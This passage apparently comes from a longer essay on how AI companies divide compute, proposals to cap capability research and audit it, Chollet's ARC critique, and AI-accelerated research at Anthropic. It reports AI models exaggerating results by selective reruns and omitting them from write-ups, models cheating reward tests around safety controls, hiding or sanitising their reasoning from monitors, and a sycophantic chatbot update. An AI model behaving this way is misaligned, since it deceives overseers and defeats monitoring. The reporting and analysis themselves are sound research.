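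Investors would pay for some growth even without customers. At Gan's starting split, where customers get 45 percent of the compute, the two effects cancel out if the company's compute would have doubled about every 13 months without customers. If it would have grown more slowly, customers bring the endpoint closer. Slower growth seems likely for a company that now depends on sales to pay for its chips, and less likely for one with a rich parent such as Google.

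### A proposal to move compute from research to customers

Some people want to use this trade-off to slow AI down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose on behalf of the AI Futures Project that companies publish how they divide their compute, let outside auditors check the figures, and then shift compute from capability research to customers and safety. They illustrate the shift with made-up shares, which do not describe any particular company:

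| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research with little effect on capability, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining few percent appear to be customer use that feeds back into training, which the proposal counts as capability work.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability work, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting policy. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

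Gan's formula gives a somewhat shorter delay. A cap that cuts the research share from 64 to 15 percent lengthens an 18-month period by about nine months and a three-year period by a little over 11 months. In Gan's scenario, the delay cannot exceed about 12.6 months, because compute doubles every six months and by then has grown enough to cancel out the cut. Slower growth in compute would lengthen the delay.

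The proposal could also weaken its own effect by giving companies more compute to sell. If the extra sales pay for more chips, research compute would still rise, because the proposal caps only its share of the total. If the company had twice as much compute throughout as it would have had otherwise, the nine-month delay would shrink to about four and a half months. An increase that large is unlikely soon, because chips are scarce and selling much more AI would probably lower its price. Limiting the amount of research compute, rather than its share, would avoid the problem.

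Companies may not adopt the cap voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow its research on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

### How auditors would check the division

Any such cap depends on knowing what companies do with their chips. The proposal's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), sets out four steps:

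1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip, for how long, and whether customers' conversations feed into training.
2. It converts the different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs, using both AI and people. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research.
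4. An independent auditor checks the report.

Companies could first publish the figures in the safety frameworks that California's law SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want companies to move the figures as soon as possible to financial reports or another place where false statements carry real penalties.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any rule for slowing AI, not just a cap on research, needs this system, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody is watching. For instance, a ban on large training runs works only if auditors know that no data centre is secretly running one.

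Lifland also argues that delaying only training runs would let unused methods accumulate, and that China or others might steal them. This is a good reason to count experiments as well, especially since final training runs use only a small part of research compute.

A company could get around the audit by renting chips elsewhere without reporting them, or by describing capability research as something else. Lifland adds that a model supposedly serving outside customers could be doing AI research and passing the results back to the company. This would be especially hard to detect if the company had promised not to keep customers' conversations, because the log would contain no transcript. Executives might also lie, or not know what their own staff were hiding.

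Misreporting can happen without deliberate deception. Dean and Larsen admit they can't draw a sharp line around capability research, and once there is a cap, managers have a reason to give every borderline project the more convenient label.

Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They think further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent for capability research. With ε at 1/2, its research would then go about 18 percent faster than the cap allows. The audit would still reveal a company that ignored the cap altogether, but a company could exceed the cap by a smaller amount without being caught and gain an advantage over more honest rivals.

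### Whether customers or capability research should pay for safety

Larsen and Dean would give safety research extra compute, all of it taken from capability research. Gan asks whether it would be better to take the compute from serving customers, and compares the two options by how much danger each removes for a given loss to customers.

Taking compute from customers reduces their current service without delaying more capable AI, while taking it from capability research delays better models but leaves current service unchanged. In Gan's main case, the extra time for safety work outweighs the longer exposure to danger, so taking a unit of compute from research removes 25 percent more danger than taking it from customers.

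Taking compute for extra safety work from capability research may also leave customers worse off than taking it from them directly, because it delays the point at which capability research ends and frees its chips. The delay deprives customers of a great deal if they could use those chips immediately, but much less if the chips are unsuited to serving them. Gan finds that the two sources are equally good when customers could use 63.5 percent of all compute after research ends. Above that share, the compute for extra safety work should come from customers, and below it, some should come from capability research as well.

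The table shows the best fixed split in each case. Under both splits, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received during the 18 months.

| Case | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | none |
| Customers can use all the freed chips | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | none |
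| Customers can use none of them | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

Starting from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 lowers all the risks but doesn't change which source is cheaper.

Whether compute should be cut from research or from customers depends partly on how much research uses. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, each percentage point taken from it causes so little delay that the cut should come from research, regardless of what customers can do with the freed chips. If it takes less than 42 percent, the cut should always come from customers. Anthropic's share is 73 percent, which Gan reads as a reason to slow research there. But that figure includes compute used by free users and employees, so the true share may be below 64 percent. OpenAI's share was about half in 2025, between the two thresholds, where the answer depends on what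 customers can do with the freed chips.

How much customers value extra service matters at least as much. Gan's main case assumes that doubling the service raises its value by about 41 percent. If the increase is only 19 percent, research should be worthwhile even when customers can use every freed chip. Studies of how demand for AI responds to price suggest that extra service may be worth even less, though they cover only short periods. The case for slowing research weakens if safety research is unproductive. If safety research produces less than about a sixth as much as Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research removes less danger than taking it from customers.

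In Gan's main case, the timing of safety work matters more than whether its compute comes from customers or capability research. The best plan that takes compute only from customers puts more than a third of all compute into safety at the start, then reduces that share to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against every later danger, and customers lose less early on because models are weaker and there are fewer chips. This plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent without delaying AI. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point.

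## Whether the chatbot boom narrowed research and made it secret

ChatGPT's success may also have changed which ideas researchers tried and whether they shared what they found. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by 5 to 10 years. His reasons were that leading companies had stopped publishing their research and that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

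### Chollet's argument

Chollet said that four years earlier, companies had openly shared all their best results. Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC Prize competition with Chollet, added that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 gave no technical detail, and neither did Google's paper on how Gemini handles long texts. Open research had produced the transformer, so Knoop thought secrecy made another such idea less likely.

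Chollet's second reason depends on his view of intelligence. He saw a language model as a vast memory, good at problems that resemble its training data, whereas he thought intelligence was what people use when they don't know what to do. He expected machines to get it from program search, in which a computer combines simple operations until it finds a program that fits the examples. Program search can learn from one or two examples, but the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to search, so he wanted a neural network to suggest which ones to try.

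He thought the search was the hard part and that nearly everyone was working on language models instead. He said that in 2015 or 2016 a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet the field advanced faster because they explored more directions.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that some researchers expected to add the missing part to language models within a couple of years by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet called that an empirical question.

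Charles Simon had made a similar case in *ChatGPT is impressive, but it may slow the emergence of AGI* (TechTalks, 2023). He argued that ChatGPT rearranged words and code without understanding them, and that researchers should copy the human brain instead. In his view, AGI needs several senses, a sense of time and a model of its surroundings with itself at the centre. He thought this was feasible because human DNA has room for only a fairly short description of the brain, though even a short description can take a very long time to find.

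The size of Chollet's estimate is hard to justify. ChatGPT was 18 months old when he spoke, so even if all progress had stopped on launch day, the field would have lost only a year and a half by then. Unless other approaches had been about to take off, he was mostly predicting that companies would keep their research secret and stick with language models for a long time when he put the loss at 5 to 10 years.

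### How much secrecy slows the field

Chollet and Knoop were right that the leading American companies had become more secretive, and OpenAI still reveals little about its best models. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that outsiders knew little about how it worked, though he was otherwise impressed.

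Secrets leak, however. According to Reece's *Astra* (2026), the news site The Information reported shortly before the launch that Astra passes information through the same block of its network several times. Researchers also take what they know to new employers. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper who helped lead Google's work on Gemini, moved to OpenAI in June 2026. Some companies still publish, too. Four months after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, DeepSeek described how to train one.

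A simple calculation shows why the length of the delay matters. Suppose three equal companies make different discoveries, all equally useful, and the total doubles every year. That is roughly what Gan's formula gives if research compute quadruples each year and ε is 1/2. Each company can use its own discoveries immediately and its rivals' after a delay of d months, so

share of all discoveries a company can use = (1 + 2 × 2^(−d/12)) / 3

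| Delay before rivals learn of a discovery | Share each company can use | How far secrecy puts it behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0 months |
| 3 months | 89% | 1.9 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 3.8 months |
| 12 months | 67% | 7.0 months |
| Rivals never learn | 33% | 19 months |

If secrecy caused a delay of four months, as with reasoning models, it would set each company back two to three months. Under the same assumptions, even total and permanent secrecy would set each company back 19 months, and a five-year setback would require 32 equal companies that shared nothing with one another.

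The calculation overstates the loss if companies make the same discoveries independently, and understates it if one company's discovery would have led to another's, because secrecy then also slows the growth in discoveries. It also leaves out university researchers, who may never learn what the companies know. Still, it suggests that secrecy among companies more plausibly delays AI development by months than by years.

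### Researchers who left universities

Many researchers who used to publish freely now work for companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI researchers who move to companies publish less and patent more. On average, they publish 65 percent fewer papers a year, according to the University of Chicago's summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. Their patents rose by 530 percent, but from a low base, since they became only 6 percentage points more likely to patent anything. Their earnings rose by 63 percent compared with people who changed jobs within universities.

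In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, so companies tend to hire people who have just shown they can do publishable work. The moves reduce public research by about 1,000 AI papers a year and about 2,000 papers a year in other areas of computer science.

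This shift began before ChatGPT. Miserocchi and colleagues find that top technology companies were already attracting large numbers of AI researchers between 2005 and 2020. According to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), companies and universities each hired about 41 percent of new AI PhDs in 2011. By 2022, companies hired 71 percent and universities 20 percent, and most of those graduates must have chosen their jobs before ChatGPT came out that November.

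The boom seems to have sped up professors' departures from universities to AI companies. 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply in 2026. Gonzalez expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there because universities can't match their computing power.

For the same reason, a professor who moves to a company may discover more while publishing less. In the short term, such moves could well speed up progress in the best models. The people who lose are those outside the companies and the students who would have learned from the professors who left. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026) describes how unequal access has become: OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of the public's, and the median researcher gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work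 from AI agents for each day of human labour.

Safety research has gained people this way too. Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious award in mathematics and minutes later announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). 爱范儿 reports that the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind to get the data, compute and budget needed for safety research on the best models.

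But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's safety claims. Some people learned of Astra's reported design from a leak, and it worried them because more of its reasoning happens inside the network, where nobody can read it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed, though Reece quotes his view that monitoring models through their written reasoning is fragile and getting harder for other reasons.

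### What happened on Chollet's own tests

Chollet's claim that language models were a detour is easier to test, because in 2019 he had published a test of the ability he thought they lacked. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of coloured-grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* reports that the best AI system solved 34 percent of the puzzles in June 2024, while most people could solve 84 percent.

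In the 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel asked whether a score of 80 percent within a year would mean that language models were on track for AGI. TwinMind's summary of the exchange, *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*, suggests that a model not trained for the test would have convinced Chollet more.

Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. It had trained on ARC's public practice puzzles, so it did not fully meet Chollet's condition. He still said, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

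Chollet and colleagues then made the puzzles harder. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), they reported a score of 3 percent for o3. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
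| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the figures of 95.8 and 70.3 percent from ARC Prize. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, although users complained of faults elsewhere.

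The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. Much of the gap between 70 and 100 percent therefore seems to come from forgetting rather than failing to understand the games.

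With either setup, progress was much faster than a dead end would allow. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

### Whether language models were a detour

Chollet has changed his view of reasoning models more than his view of what came before them. In late 2025, ARC Prize (2025) ranked them with the invention of language models in importance, but still thought AGI needed new ideas. In the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had "plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder reports that he credits the progress since 2024 to systems that adapt to a problem while working on it, and that he still wants to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

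Others shared his doubt that larger models would be enough. In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts, cited in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But besides making models larger, companies added the reinforcement learning on reasoning that Patel had described.

Some of the systems that now do well on ARC resemble the combination Chollet proposed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in which copies of a language model write small programs, test them on the examples and revise the answers. In ARC's games, the copies test guesses about the rules and record in files which ones held. GPT-6 Astra likewise turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. Marcus, who has argued for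 symbolic models of this kind for almost a decade, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating".

Chollet and Marcus can fairly claim to have identified a missing ingredient. But developers added it by building on language models rather than abandoning them, so the money spent on language models helped pay for part of Chollet's own design. Simon's argument has held up less well. Astra can explore an unfamiliar setting, model it and plan ahead without a brain-like structure or a robot body, at least in simple games. Simon also thought GPT-4 should not be expected to devise a new algorithm, but GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

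High scores on ARC do not prove that a system is generally intelligent. Marcus expects models like Astra to struggle with open-ended work in the real world, where answers are harder to check. Language models may still reach a limit in that work, but they have largely overcome the one Chollet's tests were meant to expose.

### What other approaches might have achieved

Even if language models were the right approach to advanced AI, secrecy slowed progress on them. The success of language models also doesn't show how far other approaches would have got with the same support.

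Language models and similar systems attracted nearly half of all AI funding in 2023, according to Freethink. Other approaches could still have gained money. If total funding doubled while the share going to these systems rose from a tenth to a half, for example, everything else would get 11 percent more than before. Experienced researchers are harder to add than funding. Citing the Financial Times, 爱范儿 reports that Google reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors within a year, some of them to science agents built on Gemini. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, spent time on a team improving AI's coding ability before leaving for Anthropic. Google's Pushmeet Kohli said that the science teams had widened their work without changing direction.

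A few cheap projects hint at what neglected approaches can do. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a symbolic program searcher they built without a neural network. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on a private set at $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times the cost. Combining the symbolic program with that winning system raised the score to 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard. ARC Prize also gave its top 2025 paper award to work on a tiny network that reasons by running repeatedly.

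By December 2026, however, the best entry had scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and four teams had passed 85 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Frieder's system used a language model that anyone can download, as did the Tufa Labs entry that led the ARC-AGI-3 contest in June. ARC Prize describes the Tufa Labs entry as a small model that writes and runs code. The winning entries are open source and run offline, so company secrecy did not stop outsiders from coming close to Astra's score on this one test within weeks.

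Chollet and Knoop set up the competition partly to draw researchers towards other designs, and entrants were free to use any. Many of the good results still came from language models, which is some evidence that they were the more productive approach. But language models had an advantage, because entrants could start from ones that companies had already spent heavily to train, and nobody had made a comparable investment in program search.

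## How products feed back into research, and what changes when models stay inside the company

Besides funding research, products can speed it up directly. Users' requests become training data, and their complaints show developers what to fix. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software, can also do part of its developer's research. A company needs customers to get the data, but it can keep using its agents even if it stops releasing models.

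### What users contribute

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, largely on requests that people had sent to its earlier models, so the training reflected what people wanted. But users' preferences can also be a poor guide for training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

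Little is publicly known about how much customer data companies use now. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical breakdown of a company's compute, 2 percent goes to customer requests that are later used in training, either directly or reworded. Real figures of this kind would show how much data a company uses, but the company might still learn little from that data. Some business customers also don't let developers keep their conversations.

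Customers also reveal faults by buying less. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers' dislike of three Claude Opus models.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much users speed up research. To measure this, a developer would have to train the same model with and without users' data. Users probably contribute more to tone and helpfulness than to mathematics or programming, where developers can generate problems and check the answers automatically. In programming, a developer's own staff can also stand in for customers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier developers and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI.

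### Coding agents as research tools

According to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems, up from single digits before the company began testing Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025.

Research doesn't speed up by the same factor, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, although they thought they were faster (*METR's developer productivity research*, 2026). METR tried to repeat the experiment but got no reliable figure, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In May, METR (2026) criticised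 a staff survey that Anthropic had used to judge how close AI was to automating research, for its small sample and overly coarse answer options.

Tests with a clear score show larger gains, but much research has no such score. In one safety research project that 智东西 describes, agents running on Claude proposed hypotheses and ran all the experiments themselves. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

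It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic owes to its customers. They helped pay for better coding models and tried them on more kinds of software than any one company has. But Anthropic would have had good reason to build coding agents for its own use anyway, and that reason grows stronger as the agents help more with research. Most of the work on a coding product also benefits research, because the same model serves both.

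### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of AI-assisted research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

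The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which METR applied to unreleased models as well as public ones. The result depends a good deal on the method:

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

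METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's public account had also been less alarming than its private one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two.

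A doubling of progress implies a much larger gain for individual researchers, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the study. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods. Suppose each had been adding two points a year, four in total. To reach eight points with no faster growth in compute, methods must add six, three times as many as before. Cotra's range is two to three times.
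2. Better methods take both labour and experiments to find. If the two matter equally and experimental compute doesn't change, finding methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour, the square of three.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally estimate about twelve times, but METR's work on surveys is a reason not to give their estimate much weight.

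### How much of the gain comes from compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that experimental compute stayed on its old path. When AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, so a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

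speed of improving methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and nothing else changes, methods improve about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples research compute, methods improve four times as fast. The next table shows how much more productive AI would have to make researchers, according to the formula.

| Methods improve | Gain needed if research compute is unchanged | Gain needed if research compute rises in step |
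| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times as fast | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 2.5 times as fast | 5.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 times as fast | 7.4 times | 3 times |

If Tadepalli is right, AI has helped researchers much less than Cotra estimates. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, puts AI's resulting share of the acceleration at 44 percent and added compute's at 36 percent, with 20 percent unexplained. One Anthropic researcher told METR that only ideas and compute, and no longer code, were holding the work back.

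The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is the assumption that a company can keep adding compute at a constant cost. AI's share returns to 80 percent if each doubling of research compute makes further compute about 2.5 times as expensive. Chip rental prices rose by only about 30 percent in early 2026, which supports Tadepalli's argument, though a company that takes chips from customers also loses the revenue from those customers. Tadepalli also infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from data on how much compute Anthropic used.

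Both sides can agree that AI set off the acceleration, since the extra experiments became worth running once AI could write the code for them. But those experiments also need compute, which customers and investors pay for. If compute accounts for a third of the gain, AI-assisted research still depends heavily on their money.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2026) raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This could also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models.

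Model size may also matter. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. METR may have evidence against both objections in the material that Anthropic removed.

The dispute also affects forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that extra labour alone can double the speed of research, which would rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute limits progress. Davidson thinks compute could still become a limit later. The inference is weaker if Anthropic's experimental compute grew along with the labour.

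### What AI can discover alone

METR measured people and AI working together. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone. Owen and Bye asked two models to invent a training method that would match one people had recently developed, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

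GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training considerably, and at equal training times it achieved 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the score. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's barely mentioned them. Researchers save less time by using AI if they have to check every result.

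Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper's text, so the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but in much AI research it isn't.

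These results are compatible with METR's, because a whole company can speed up when people choose the ideas, catch the errors and let AI do the rest. The test also covered only one human method, and both companies have released stronger models since. AI does produce original work in mathematics. Michael Parekh's *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers posed in 1859. But a computer can check a proof line by line, while researchers have to test a new training method in slow, noisy experiments.

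### Why Anthropic's business depends on AI that builds AI

According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's filing is "closing the loop", the company's phrase for agents that build and train their own successors. Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Sales depend on having one of the best models, and a rival whose AI speeds up its research would soon have better ones. A company selling shares has to list its risks, so the warning doesn't prove that rivals would win, but it does give shareholders a reason to want faster research.

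The filing also warns that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that this requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but said the models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold.

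On September 12, while METR was measuring the acceleration inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an appeal for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). His appeal is consistent with that acceleration if one company can't slow down alone without losing, as the filing also implies.

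### Models that stay inside the company

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The report, which Parekh summarises, drew on more than two dozen sources. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

The anonymous sources had two technical worries. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, even when that means getting around safety controls. The second is that the most advanced models seem to hide their reasoning, or write out a harmless version of it for the people watching. It isn't clear how many of the sources' colleagues agree.

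OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases; it had already shelved one model that autumn. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe, and that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security. Delaying a release may not slow AI development the way delaying training does.

When Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in spring 2026, it limited access because of concerns about cybersecurity. The public could still see some of what the model could do. Import AI, for example, reports that it scored 93.9 percent on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software.

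Even when a model is on sale, the public gets a limited view of it. Parekh writes that an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours during a research run at Anthropic, while a customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million in that time.

### What weakens and what continues

Public scrutiny suffers most when companies keep models internal. Independent researchers can't test these models, and voters judge AI by older products. Voters may also miss a change in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and didn't lastingly accelerate, but that the internal models rule this out.

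Reports from inside the companies could fill part of the gap. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. METR's experience suggests the limits of this approach, since the public got METR's conclusions without most of the evidence.

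Customer pressure also weakens, since nobody can complain about a model they haven't used or switch to a rival over its faults. The developer loses the data its users would have supplied, too. Staff can replace some of this feedback and data for programming, but they are a poor substitute for millions of people who want help with other things. But the chips that would have served the new model to customers become available for research.

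A developer that kept its best models internal would still have capital, at least for a while. Anthropic's public offering raised $81 billion in the week before the Axios report. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion by then and still had $131 billion. It can also keep selling its older models. Those would sell for longer if every developer held back its best models, because customers couldn't buy anything better elsewhere. If only one did, it could soon lose sales to rivals that kept releasing theirs, and it would still have to pay for the compute it had committed to.

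Rivalry also continues without a mass-market product. The limited preview of Mythos was enough for Sergey Brin to urge Google's staff to move faster, and competitors can learn from a famous proof what an unreleased model can do. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives every company a reason to take people out of the process. That advantage would come from faster research, which a company can achieve without releasing the model that does the work.

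## Whether selling to the public makes companies more careful

A company that sells AI to the public has commercial reasons to make it safe. Customers can stop using a product that misleads them, people it harms can sue, and the company can learn from failures while its models are still too weak to do much damage. But the company also has to meet launch dates and compete with rivals, which can leave less time and fewer chips for safety work. Extra care slows development only if it affects training as well as releases.

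### The argument for releasing in steps

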